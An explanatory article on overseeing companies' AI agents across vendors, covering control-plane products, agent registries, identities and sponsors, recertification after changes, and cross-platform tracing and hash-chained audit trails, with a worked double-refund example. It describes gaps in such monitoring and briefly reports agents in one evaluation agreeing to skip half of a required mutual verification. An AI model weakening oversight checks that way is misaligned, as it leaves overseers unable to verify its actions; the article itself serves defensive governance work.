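# Overseeing AI agents in companies: central governance, tracing, KPI measurement and accountability across vendors

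## How companies came to run AI agents from many vendors

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. A tool call is the agent's request to another system, for example to read a customer's record, send an email or pay a refund. Many large companies now run hundreds or thousands of agents, usually built with or bought from several suppliers. By late 2026, companies could also buy products to list, monitor and partly control these agents from one place.

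### Agents, chatbots and scripts

An agent works in a loop. A developer writes instructions for the model, such as to settle refund claims under the returns policy, and gives it a list of tools with short descriptions. When a claim comes in, the model usually starts by writing a structured line of text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the order number to look up. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches its step limit. The model can reach the payment system only through this software, so a company can record each tool call there or, in some set-ups, refuse it.

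A simple chatbot only gives answers. If it tells a shopper that the shop owes her $80, an employee still has to pay her. A scripted automation can make payments itself, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, such as paying if the warehouse has scanned the parcel and the price is under $50. Anyone who reads the script can predict what it will do. An agent can also make payments, but its model works out the steps as it goes. It may check the order history first for one shopper and ask another for a photograph first, because the two worded their complaints differently. Reading the agent's instructions is not enough to predict which payments it will make, so someone has to check what it actually did.

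In practice, agents are hard to separate from fixed workflows and chatbots. Many products sold as agents follow a largely fixed workflow, and many chatbots now have a few tools. Definitions vary too. In one survey, IBM counted as an agent any system using AI that can start, coordinate or carry out a series of steps without much human involvement. That definition does not require a language model and would include a good deal of older automation. Anyone comparing counts of agents should check which definition each count uses.

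### The parties, and why there are so many of them

Several parties are involved in a single refund. The model developer trains the language model; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The platform vendor sells the agent platform, such as Salesforce Agentforce or Amazon Bedrock, on which people build and run the agent. The deployer is the company that uses the agent, and it should have an owner, a named person responsible for that agent. The customer may not know that an agent is involved. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Google develops models and sells an agent platform, while Amazon Bedrock offers models from a range of developers, so knowing the platform is not enough to identify the model's developer.

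Most large companies that deploy AI agents use platforms from more than one vendor. Microsoft (2026) describes a typical case, in which a sales team builds in Salesforce Agentforce, a data team in Databricks Genie and the developers in Amazon Bedrock. Each platform may have its own management console and its own list of agents. Each team's choice is reasonable, since the sales team's records are already in Salesforce and the data team's tables are already in Databricks. The difficulty comes when someone has to account for all the company's agents. Florian Douetteau, the chief executive of the data-software company Dataiku, told Sugue (2026), in *Dataiku launches cross-platform AI agent management tool*, that "nobody set out to build it this way", and that a bank that knows exactly how many servers it has can't say the same about its agents. Dataiku sells a product for counting agents, but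 his description matches what technology executives report about their own companies.

An online kitchen-equipment retailer might run AI agents on three vendors' platforms. Its customer-service team runs a refund agent on Salesforce Agentforce. Its data team runs a fraud agent on Databricks, which scores each claim for signs of abuse. Its developers wrote an agent on Amazon Bedrock that reads and answers customer email. When a shopper writes that her $80 coffee grinder arrived broken, the agents process her claim without involving an employee. The email agent looks up the order and passes the claim to the refund agent, which requests a score from the fraud agent, gets a low one and calls the payment system. The email agent then tells the shopper that her money is on its way.

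Now suppose she receives the $80 twice. The Salesforce console shows two payments, each backed by a proper request. The Databricks console shows two low fraud scores, both reasonable. Amazon's console shows that an email agent passed the claim on, got no answer in time and passed it on again. Each record may be accurate, but to see that they describe a single mistake, someone has to compare all three and know that they concern the same claim. The retailer may have no employee with access to all three consoles.

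### The control plane becomes a product

The industry's answer took its name from networking, where the control plane is the part of a network that decides where traffic should go, as distinct from the equipment that carries it. For agents, a control plane is a management layer above the agent platforms that lists, watches and in part controls the agents on them. Microsoft attached the term to a product in November 2025, when it announced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents". Its argument was that companies should manage agents much as they manage people, with the accounts, permissions and security software they already have. The announcement named five capabilities:

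- a registry, meaning a central list of the company's agents
- control over what each agent may access
- a map of the links among agents, users and data
- connections to office software and company data
- security

To show the need, Microsoft cited a study it had sponsored, in which the market researcher IDC forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028. At the time, companies could try the product only through an early-access programme.

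A month later, in December 2025, the research firm Forrester outlined the category in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, which sorts the technology into three "planes". The build plane is where people create and run agents, and it includes the retailer's three platforms. The orchestration plane fits agents into a business process alongside steps that involve no AI, so that a claim can move from the inbox through the fraud check and payment to the accounts. The control plane supervises agents regardless of who built them or which vendor's platform they run on.

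Forrester argues that the control plane should be separate because a company cannot rely on an agent platform to police itself when that platform behaves unpredictably. It cites Airbnb, which runs product experiments under guardrails that sit outside the service being tested and halt an experiment when its metrics drift too far, and JPMorgan, where a risk function validates models independently of the teams that build them. Both are good precedents for independent oversight but weaker ones for a market that spans vendors, because Airbnb and JPMorgan each supervise internal systems, whereas a control plane over the retailer's agents can work only with the data and controls that Salesforce, Databricks and Amazon give it.

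The planes are also less separate than the scheme suggests. Forrester acknowledges that vendors blur them, and its own definition of a control plane includes orchestrating agents. It observed that control planes at the time were early and uneven, and mostly confined to a single vendor's ecosystem. It expected a clearer market to form within one to two years.

The market formed at the fast end of that range. Dataiku presented a competing product, Agent Management, in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Dataiku is evolving into the orchestration layer for enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the product would measure each agent against key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers a business uses to tell whether work is going well. Dataiku planned to launch it in April, but according to Sugue it became generally available in October. Microsoft had put Agent 365 on general sale in May.

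At the end of October Gartner, another research firm, published its first ranking of what it calls AI agent management platforms. The ranking, a Magic Quadrant, plots suppliers by ability to execute and completeness of vision. Gartner's *AI Agent Management Platforms Reviews and Ratings* defines the products as central software that manages agents "independent of where they are deployed". It gives the cost of agents as much weight as their conduct, while Forrester's list of key features does not include cost, so the two firms' definitions overlap but are not identical.

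*IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) reproduces a chart that includes Microsoft, IBM, ServiceNow, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services. Salesforce and Amazon sell the platforms on which two of the retailer's agents run. Microsoft similarly sells both Copilot Studio, for building agents, and Agent 365, for supervising them. Such vendors may still supervise agents well, but they are less independent than Forrester had in mind. Gartner raises a related caution in its assessment of Microsoft, quoted at length in *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* (Quickenden, 2026). Agent 365 can discover agents on Bedrock or Agentforce and copy them into its registry, but it provides richer monitoring and controls for agents that developers built with Microsoft's own tools or connected through its software kit. All three of the retailer's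 agents would start with the more limited monitoring and controls.

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. This is good evidence that companies want a list of their agents, or at least that the lists fill quickly once a company connects its platforms. But the total counts only registry entries, so it is poor evidence about oversight. It does not show how many of those agents do any work, how many have an owner who knows about them, or how many Agent 365 could stop. Microsoft had meanwhile changed its label for the product from "control plane" to "observability platform", which suggests visibility more than control.

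### How few companies can count their agents

Most of the numbers on this subject come from companies with something to sell, which is a reason for caution, but they mostly support the same conclusion.

IBM, which sells agent management software, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives with the consultancy Oxford Economics between January and April 2026. Of those executives, 70% said teams across the business deploy technology faster than the IT department can track it, and two-thirds said their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully control (IBM, 2026). Only 11% called themselves completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. The full study, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), adds that more than two-thirds said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. Respondents reported an average of 54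 agent incidents in the past year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. That average covers only the incidents companies detected, so it probably leaves out mistakes by agents they did not know about.

The counts of agents are less reliable. IBM's respondents expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, a rise of 38%, which implies about 1,200 at the time of the survey. Quickenden reports that Gartner put the average for a global Fortune 500 company at fewer than 15 in 2025 and forecast more than 150,000 by the end of 2028. IBM's sample also leans towards very large organisations, with average revenue of $14.4 billion. Fast growth alone is unlikely to have turned 15 agents into 1,200 within months. It seems more likely that the two firms counted different things. IBM's study also gives growth of 38% overall but between 60% and 87% across regions, and these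 figures cannot be the same kind of average.

The inventory figure that vendors repeat most comes from another IBM study, *AI in Motion* (2026), which found that only 18% of organisations maintain a complete AI inventory and 12% have orchestration platforms in place. At its October launch, Dataiku cited IBM research as showing that "fewer than one in five" keep a complete and current list. The 18% refers to AI systems in general, so the share with a complete list of agents could be higher, since a company might list every agent but lose track of an old forecasting model. It could also be lower, because executives who believe their inventory is complete cannot easily tell what is missing.

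OutSystems, which sells a platform for building and governing software and agents, paid a third party to survey nearly 1,900 IT leaders in December 2025 and January 2026. *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* reports that 96% of organisations already used agents in some form and 38% mixed custom-built agents with ready-made ones. While 94% expressed concern about sprawl, the uncontrolled spread of AI tools, 12% had put in a central platform to manage it. A companion article, *The State of AI Development in 2026* (Alexander, 2026), adds that 41% relied mainly on rules set project by project or ad hoc. IBM also reports a figure of 12%, but it asked about a different kind of platform, so the match is probably a coincidence.

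These surveys cannot support the sales claim that often comes with them, that central management makes companies faster or richer. IBM reports that organisations with strong built-in controls deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. But companies with thousands of agents also have the most reason to build such controls, so the number of agents could easily be the cause of the controls rather than the result. Alexander writes at one point that organisations with centralised governance iterate 58% faster, and later that 58% of them report faster iteration, which is a much weaker claim. The surveys seem to give better support to the narrower finding that most large companies run agents, but only a minority say they have a full inventory or one place from which to manage them.

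The retailer that paid the coffee grinder claim twice is probably in the majority. To fix the problem, its managers have to find out which agents exist, what they did, and who could have stopped them. They also need to know whether the agents did the work well, which a count of settled claims doesn't measure. Someone at the retailer or one of its suppliers has to be accountable for the missing $80.

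## Knowing which agents exist, who they are and who owns them

To investigate the double refund, the kitchen-equipment retailer first needs a registry, a central list of its three agents that gives the owner, purpose, permissions and status of each. A separate record, called a trace, shows what an agent did on one task.

### What an entry needs

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a scheme for governing machine identities, the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to gain access to other systems. Their registry entry has an owner, a business purpose, a start date, access grants, connected systems and a date for the next review. Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What's New in Agent 365*, describe Microsoft's registry, which adds fields such as publisher, platform, deployment status and certifications. Neither list mentions the model's version, which a company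 needs if it wants to know whether the agent it tested is the agent now running. A full entry for the retailer's refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The permanent ID under which the agent signs in |
| Platform and publisher | Salesforce Agentforce; built in-house |
| Purpose | Settle refund claims of up to $100 under the returns policy |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
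| Permissions | Read orders; pay refunds of up to $100 |
| Connections | Order database, payment system, fraud agent, email agent |
| Model and configuration | Model name and release; version 7 of the instructions |
| Status | Live since 3 March |
| Certification | Passed 1 September; next review 1 December |

Software can often copy an agent's permissions and platform name from the platform. A person usually has to enter the agent's purpose and owner, so those fields are probably the most often blank or out of date.

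### How agents get onto the list

Vendors most often promote scanning as the way to find agents. An administrator gives the registry a credential for an agent platform, and the registry requests that platform's list of agents through its programming interface. In a 2026 preview of Microsoft's version, the administrator chose a platform and a region, entered the credentials and pressed a button to copy the list. Scheduled copying was due in a later release, so the list stayed out of date until the administrator pressed the button again. A scan misses agents on platforms that nobody connected, and it can miss agents in another region or account. It also misses an agent that a developer wrote as an ordinary program on a rented server, because no agent platform lists it.

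Scanning for agents also creates a security risk. Microsoft's set-up instructions for Amazon Bedrock call for a key that can run and delete agents as well as list them, so anyone who stole the key could run or delete a company's agents.

A company can register agents at deployment, when someone publishes them. Agents published from Foundry, one of Microsoft's development platforms, appear in Microsoft's registry automatically if the company subscribes. Kurtz and Krawiecka want a stricter process, in which no agent goes live until someone has documented the business reason, named an owner, limited its access, completed a security review and entered it in the registry. This catches agents before they do any harm, but only if their builders follow the process, and a developer who runs an unpublished test agent on real refund claims bypasses it.

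Employees also run agents on their own computers. A shadow agent is one that people use without going through the company's approval process, so it has no registry entry and often no security review. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* announced a preview that finds such agents on Windows devices. The preview detected only OpenClaw at first, and Microsoft planned to add others such as Claude Code. This kind of detection relies on recognising particular programs, so it can miss unfamiliar ones, and it is unlikely to cover employees' personal laptops. It can show that OpenClaw is on a computer in the accounts department, but not what the employee uses it for.

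That leaves manual entry by a developer or owner. This works for any agent, but someone has to remember to add the agent and to update its entry whenever it changes. The retailer could look for gaps by comparing its registry with its bills from model developers and the accounts in its payment log. An account that pays refunds but matches no entry may well belong to an unlisted agent.

### Two products that fill a registry

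Dataiku Agent Management relies mainly on scanning. Dataiku reports that the product connects to eight platforms: Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure Foundry, Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Databricks, Snowflake Cortex and Dataiku's own. An administrator selects a platform and signs in, and the software builds the inventory from the platform's APIs and log streams. For agents built in other ways, it accepts records in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does. OpenTelemetry only helps find agents that someone has set up to produce these records.

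As Dataiku acknowledges, the retailer would learn only what each agent's platform exposes. One platform might supply an agent's instructions, tools and creator, while another supplies little more than a name. Dataiku also promises that each agent arrives with an owner and a stated purpose, but a scan can copy these only if the platform holds them, and the person who created an agent is not always the person responsible for it. Dataiku observes that the first scan tends to find agents the central team didn't know about, which is easy to believe because few companies claim to have a full inventory.

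Microsoft's product, which it now calls connected platforms, also copies outside agents into a registry, and then gives each one an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-in. Coverage grew quickly during 2026. In May the preview copied agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft later added Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. On 17 November Microsoft announced that it was extending Entra identities, which Bedrock agents could already receive, to agents from these sources:

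- Salesforce Agentforce, Databricks, Snowflake, Google Vertex AI and Amazon AgentCore
- Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI
- Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath

This was a preview whose capabilities varied by platform, and Microsoft expected to complete the rollout in December. The preview covered all three of the retailer's platforms in principle, but in early December the retailer still had to check whether each agent had received an identity.

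An Entra identity controls access only to systems that accept Entra's sign-in. If the refund agent reaches the payment system with a key stored in Salesforce, disabling its Entra identity would probably not stop the payments.

### What an agent identity is

An agent identity is a unique record of an agent that other systems can check when the agent requests access. The agent, or software acting for it, has to prove this identity with a credential, such as a cryptographic key, because anyone can give another agent the same name.

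Microsoft's Entra Agent ID separates an agent's identity from its credentials. Each agent identity has a permanent number and a display name that people can change, but no password or key. The credentials belong to a template called a blueprint, which represents one kind of agent. When an agent needs access to another system, the blueprint's credentials are used to obtain a token, a digital pass that identifies the agent and that the other system checks. An administrator can disable every agent of one kind through its blueprint. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials could probably act as any of those agents.

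An agent can use a person's rights or its own. If an employee asks an agent to sort her inbox, the agent works with delegated rights, and the Entra token identifies her as the user and the agent as acting for her. A refund agent that runs overnight with nobody signed in needs its own rights, and its token identifies only the agent. In both cases, an investigator can later tell that an agent was involved.

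This is no longer true if the employee gives the agent her password or lets it run in her account. Other systems then record the agent's actions as hers. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. Pozin and Baroudi describe a related fault where an agent's tools run on the credentials of the person who built it. If a senior developer built the agent, a shopper's request could reach the order database with all of that developer's rights.

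Shared service accounts cause the same trouble among agents. A service account is an account for software rather than a person. Suppose the refund agent, the email agent and an old accounting script all use one called "payments". The payment log shows that "payments" sent $80 at 02:14 and again at 02:16. All three programs hold the same key and can make the same request, so the log doesn't show which one sent each payment, and nobody can recover that information from it later. The retailer can compare the times with each platform's own records, but this identifies only the likely sender, and may not do even that if two agents were active at 02:16. Sharing credentials seems to be common. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an Entro Labs finding that 45.6% of teams rely on shared keys when agents connect to one another.

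Separate identities help only if someone can find them in the records. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other accounts by default. An agent's actions are listed under applications, or under users if the agent also has a user account. An investigator has to look up the ID from the log to see what kind of account it belongs to.

### Identity, authorisation and ownership

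An agent's identity shows which agent acted, its authorisation defines what it may do, such as paying refunds of up to $100, and its ownership determines who in the company is responsible for it. A company can get one of these right and the others wrong, and the usual error is to treat a verified identity as permission. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification and authorisation separately. They ask how a company can limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

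Permissions can also combine to give an agent an ability that nobody approved. If one manager lets the refund agent update customers' bank details and another lets it pay refunds, the agent can send money to an account it entered itself. Each permission is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who checks one system at a time will not see the problem. A registry that lists an agent's permissions across all systems makes it much easier to spot.

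Microsoft uses "owner" for an agent's technical administrator and "sponsor" for the person accountable for the agent's purpose, which is closer to the ordinary sense of an owner. Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but an owner is optional. A sponsor can disable an agent but can't change its settings, so the role suits a business manager. The documentation is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can also re-enable the agent.

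A required sponsor field does not ensure that anyone chose the sponsor carefully. If an employee creates an identity through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. A sponsor can also be a group, which keeps the role filled when one member leaves but makes it easier for each member to assume that another is watching the agent. The registry entry alone does not show whether a named owner is answerable for the agent.

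### Sub-agents, bought agents and departed owners

Some agents start other agents. The refund agent might start a helper for each claim to read the shopper's photographs, and each helper might exist for only twenty seconds. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identifying details should be fixed or last only for a task. Permanent identities for every helper would soon become unmanageable. Microsoft limits outside management platforms that use their own permissions to 250 agent identities per blueprint, and a retailer with 200 claims a day would reach that limit on the second day unless it reused or deleted some. It seems more sensible to register the parent and each kind of helper, give each helper a temporary identifier linked to the parent, and hold the parent's owner responsible for all of them.

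The helper should also have fewer rights than its parent, since reading photographs doesn't require the power to pay. NIST points to emerging specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, that carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. Ordinary software has to enforce such limits. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which a stated policy required two agents to verify each other. In one run the agents agreed that only one of them would verify the other, apparently because the language models treated the policy as negotiable.

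Bought software raises a different difficulty, because an agent may arrive as a new feature in a product the retailer already uses. Microsoft's scheme can handle this if the supplier takes part. The supplier publishes a blueprint, which creates a separate agent identity in each customer's directory, and the customer names its own sponsor. Even then, Microsoft lists "registered" and "observable" as separate capabilities of partner products, so a listed product may not let the customer see the agent's activity. If the supplier does not take part, a scan is unlikely to find the agent, and the retailer may have to rely on a contract that requires the supplier to announce it. The natural owner is the employee who can turn the feature off or end the contract, even though the supplier controls how the agent works.

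When an agent's owner leaves the company, nobody is left to say that the agent is no longer needed. The agent can then easily become what Kurtz and Krawiecka call "orphaned", meaning an AI identity that stays active after the project or need behind it has ended. They give orphaned identities their highest severity rating, based on expert judgement. Microsoft offers workflows that email the sponsor's manager and co-sponsors and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that if a company has not set them up, the transfer happens silently, so a manager could inherit forty agents without knowing it. Counting blank owner fields in the registry would miss this problem, because every field would contain a current employee's name. A better check is to require each new owner to confirm the agent's purpose and permissions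 within, say, two weeks, and to suspend the agent if they don't.

### When a changed agent needs a new certificate

Certification is a recorded decision, based on tests, that an agent may do a particular job. Dataiku's product checks each agent against a list of risks, such as excessive access or shared credentials, and repeatedly tests it on a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. Certification is difficult because agents change constantly, and a company has to decide which changes require a new certificate.

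An agent may need a new certificate after an update even though it is still the same agent. The refund agent remains the same agent through any number of updates when deciding who answers for past refunds, as long as its identifier and records are continuous. Two versions should count as the same for certification only if they share everything that could alter the test results or the possible harm: the model release, instructions, tools, data, permissions and job. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $100 to $500, the agent needs a new certificate even though the software is otherwise identical, because its mistakes can now cost five times as much. The tests remain valid if only the display name or owner changes, though a new owner has to accept responsibility. Two agents from one blueprint may need separate certificates if they have access to different data.

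The registry therefore has to record the exact version. Amazon Bedrock agents have numbered versions and aliases, which are stable names that point to a version. If developers switch the alias "production" from version 7 to version 8, a registry that records only the alias will show no change. Microsoft's scan requests permission to read versions and aliases from Bedrock, but the permissions it lists for Google Vertex AI do not mention versions, so the same registry may detect version changes better on Bedrock than on Vertex AI.

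A silent model update is harder to catch, because the developer changes the model without changing its name. The agent's identifier, instructions and permissions still match the certified version, but it may now judge claims differently. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model, and the same is true if the model has merely changed. They suggest hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a measurement of the running software, but they place it late in their plan for companies. A retailer that rents a model over the internet can't take that measurement itself. It can choose a dated release, if the developer offers one and promises not to alter it, and it can repeat its tests on a schedule. If the agent handles 200 claims a day and is tested every 30 days, a changed model could settle up to 6,000 claims before the next test.

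## Tracing: recording what an agent did

The registry lists the kitchen-equipment retailer's agents and their owners. To find out why a shopper received $80 twice, the retailer also needs a record of what those agents did with her claim.

### Spans, traces and audit trails

A span is the record of one step, such as a payment or a call to a language model. It includes the start time, the duration, the result and the identity of the agent that took the step. A trace is the linked set of spans from one task. Each span except the first includes a reference to the span that led to it, so software can draw the trace as a tree.

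Companies kept logs and metrics long before they had agents. A log line is a program's record of a single event, such as an $80 refund on order 58213 at 02:15, and it usually leaves out what led to the event. A metric summarises many events in one number, such as refunds paid per hour, so one extra $80 refund would hardly change it. A trace is more useful for reconstructing a task because it puts events from several programs in order and connects each one to its cause.

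An audit trail is a record that a company keeps complete and protects from alteration so that someone else can check it later. A trace can become part of one, but engineers developed tracing to find faults, so many companies keep only a sample of their traces and delete them after a few weeks. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes that an agent's audit trail should record each tool call with its parameters, the request that triggered it, the agent's reasoning and the time. Yu's short code example records the time, the session and the name of the action but leaves out the parameters, so for the refund agent it would record a payment without its amount.

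### One refund as a trace

The table shows the shopper's claim as a trace, assuming all three agent platforms recorded their steps under the same trace identifier. Each span's number shows its place in the tree, so span 1.3 led to spans 1.3.1 to 1.3.3. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and model developers usually charge by the token. The table leaves out several model calls to save space.

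| Span | Agent | Model or tool | Start, duration | Input | Result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email agent | Whole task | 02:13:58, 131 s | Shopper's message | Reply sent | |
| 1.1 | Email agent | Model A | 02:13:59, 3 s | Shopper's message | Request to look up order 58213 | 1,900 |
| 1.2 | Email agent | Order lookup | 02:14:02, 1 s | Order 58213 | Coffee grinder, $80 | |
| 1.3 | Email agent | Call to refund agent | 02:14:05, 60 s | Claim on order 58213 | No answer in time | |
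| 1.3.1 | Fraud agent | Model B | 02:14:08, 40 s | Claim on order 58213 | Risk score 4 out of 100 | 700 |
| 1.3.2 | Refund agent | Model C | 02:14:49, 3 s | Claim and score | Request to pay $80 | 2,400 |
| 1.3.3 | Refund agent | Payment system | 02:14:53, 14 s | Order 58213, $80 | Paid | |
| 1.4 | Email agent | Call to refund agent | 02:15:06, 58 s | Claim on order 58213 | Refund paid | |
| 1.4.1 | Fraud agent | Model B | 02:15:09, 45 s | Claim on order 58213 | Risk score 4 out of 100 | 700 |
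| 1.4.2 | Refund agent | Model C | 02:15:55, 3 s | Claim and score | Request to pay $80 | 2,400 |
| 1.4.3 | Refund agent | Payment system | 02:16:00, 3 s | Order 58213, $80 | Paid | |
| 1.5 | Email agent | Send email | 02:16:08, 1 s | Text of the reply | Sent | |

An investigator can see from this trace that both payments came from a single claim. The email agent waited 60 seconds for the refund agent, gave up at 02:15:05 and sent the claim again a second later. The payment system didn't confirm the first payment until 02:15:07. The repeat used another 3,100 tokens. The retailer could prevent another double payment by giving each claim a number and having the payment system refuse a second refund with the same number. The trace doesn't show whether the grinder was broken or who set the 60-second limit.

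### Shared names for the fields

Three vendors may use three different names for the same field, and a central store can't easily combine their spans until they agree. The OpenTelemetry standard includes conventions that fix the names and meanings. Its fields for generative AI begin with "gen_ai". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out these main fields for a call to an agent:

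| Field | What it records | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The kind of step, such as invoke_agent or execute_tool | Required |
| gen_ai.provider.name | The AI provider | Required |
| gen_ai.agent.id, .name and .version | Which agent, and which version of it | If available or applicable |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The conversation the step belongs to | If available |
| gen_ai.request.model | The model the agent asked for | If available |
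| gen_ai.response.model | The model that answered | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and .output_tokens | Text read and written | Recommended |
| gen_ai.input.messages and gen_ai.system_instructions | What people and programs wrote to the model | Only if the company opts in |

A span can follow these conventions and still lack the agent's version, the token count and the text of the shopper's complaint. The provider field can also be wrong. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the recording software may be unable to identify which one is answering.

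The field that records which model answered helps the retailer detect some of the silent updates that can undermine an agent's certificate. In OpenTelemetry's examples, an agent requests "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". If the second name changes, the retailer knows it is using a different release. The retailer can't detect a change from this field if the developer changes the model but keeps the full name.

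The conventions have changed often. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reviewed the tools that produce these records. Groves found that some rename the standard fields and one sends numbers as text, while Microsoft's Agent Framework and Amazon's Strands follow the conventions almost exactly. Groves warns that mismatched names can fill a dashboard with zeros without producing an error message.

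In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into their own repository (Datadog, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development", meaning that they could change, and that the new repository had no official release. A November post by OpenTelemetry (2026) describes fitting the conventions to each agent framework and keeping the result up to date. A company that adopts the conventions now should probably expect to update its searches and dashboards more than once.

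### How a trace crosses from one vendor to another

When the email agent starts work, its software creates a random trace identifier and gives each span its own identifier. When the agent calls the refund agent, the software puts the trace identifier and the current span's identifier in a header, which is technical information sent with the request. The refund agent's platform reads the header and records its own steps under the same trace identifier, with the email agent's span as their parent. It adds a similar header when the refund agent calls the fraud agent. Each platform then sends its spans to a central store, which builds the tree by matching the identifiers. A web standard, W3C Trace Context, defines the header's format.

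The tree stays whole only if every platform takes part. If the refund agent's platform ignores the header, it starts a new trace with a new identifier for each call. The retailer then has three traces with nothing to connect them. One shows the email agent making two calls, and the other two each end in a payment. If the platform reads the header but doesn't pass it on, the fraud agent's steps are missing from the tree. A vendor might also record everything correctly but not let its customers export the spans.

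The retailer can sometimes repair a broken trace by matching order numbers and times. This is unreliable if a shopper makes two claims on one order, or if a platform doesn't record the order number. Including a claim number in the ordinary data of every call is safer, because even a platform that ignores tracing headers has to handle its input.

Some companies send their agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and the models and tools they use. A gateway can record traffic to several vendors in one format. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway records only what passes through it. It misses the steps inside an agent and any call that bypasses it.

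*Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (Forrester, 2026) reports a late-February poll of 47 technology vendors. Of these, 79% regarded agent control planes as a distinct product category, 92% had made a manager or team responsible for agent governance, and 40% had customers formally asking for such a product. The poll shows interest in the market but doesn't measure the state of its standards. Forrester's analyst argues that important standards are missing. According to the analyst, OpenTelemetry doesn't yet connect spans across different orchestration systems, no mature standard lets an agent's permissions and cost limits travel with it, and platforms lack a common format for passing on an order to suspend an agent or withdraw a tool. This argument is more useful here than the poll, because the missing connection between systems would split the retailer's trace.

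### When a trace can serve as evidence

If the refund agent's developers dispute the retailer's account of the double payment, the trace has to be good enough evidence to convince someone who has reason to doubt it.

The record has to be complete, and sampling makes that unlikely. If each of the three platforms independently keeps a random 10% of its traces, the retailer has all three parts of a claim only once in 1,000 claims, or about once every five days at 200 claims a day. The platforms can use the header to share the decision to keep a trace, so that they all keep the same claims, but the retailer still loses nine claims in ten. For payments, it should keep every trace and regularly compare them with the payment system's records. A payment without a matching span would reveal a gap in the traces.

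Programs can also lose information before it reaches a trace. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and concluded that weak error handling and limited logging often hid their causes. Mismatched data formats and changes in other software accounted for about half of the causes. A trace that covers only the model's steps might miss many of these causes.

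Small clock errors matter when events are seconds apart. In the refund trace, the payment system confirmed the payment two seconds after the email agent gave up. If the refund platform's clock was three seconds fast, the confirmation actually came one second before the deadline, and the retailer should look for a fault in how the refund agent returned its answer. The links between spans show that a request came before the payment it caused, but not which of two events on different platforms finished first.

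The retailer may not notice the double payment until it closes its quarterly accounts. If it deletes traces after 30 days, the evidence could be gone by then. The law sets minimum retention periods for some AI systems, but a company should also consider how long it takes to discover its own errors.

A hash chain can reveal later changes to the record. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint:

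hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is record n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting fingerprint. If someone changes the amount in record 3 from $80 to $60, the recalculated h₃ no longer matches the stored one, and neither do any later fingerprints. Append-only storage serves a similar purpose by letting programs add records but not change or delete them.

Someone who controls all the stored records could still change record 3 and recalculate every later fingerprint. To guard against this, the retailer can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, who can then detect a rewritten chain. But a hash chain can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded or correct a record that was false from the start.

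*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident audit trails as one reason it is hard to find the cause of an agent's harmful actions. Several companies now offer such records. Traccia, a product built on OpenTelemetry, adds fingerprints made with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and assembles the traces into evidence for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe the fingerprints as tamper-resistant, though they work for Algen.AI, the company behind the product. They also note that recording an agent's behaviour doesn't enforce any policy on it.

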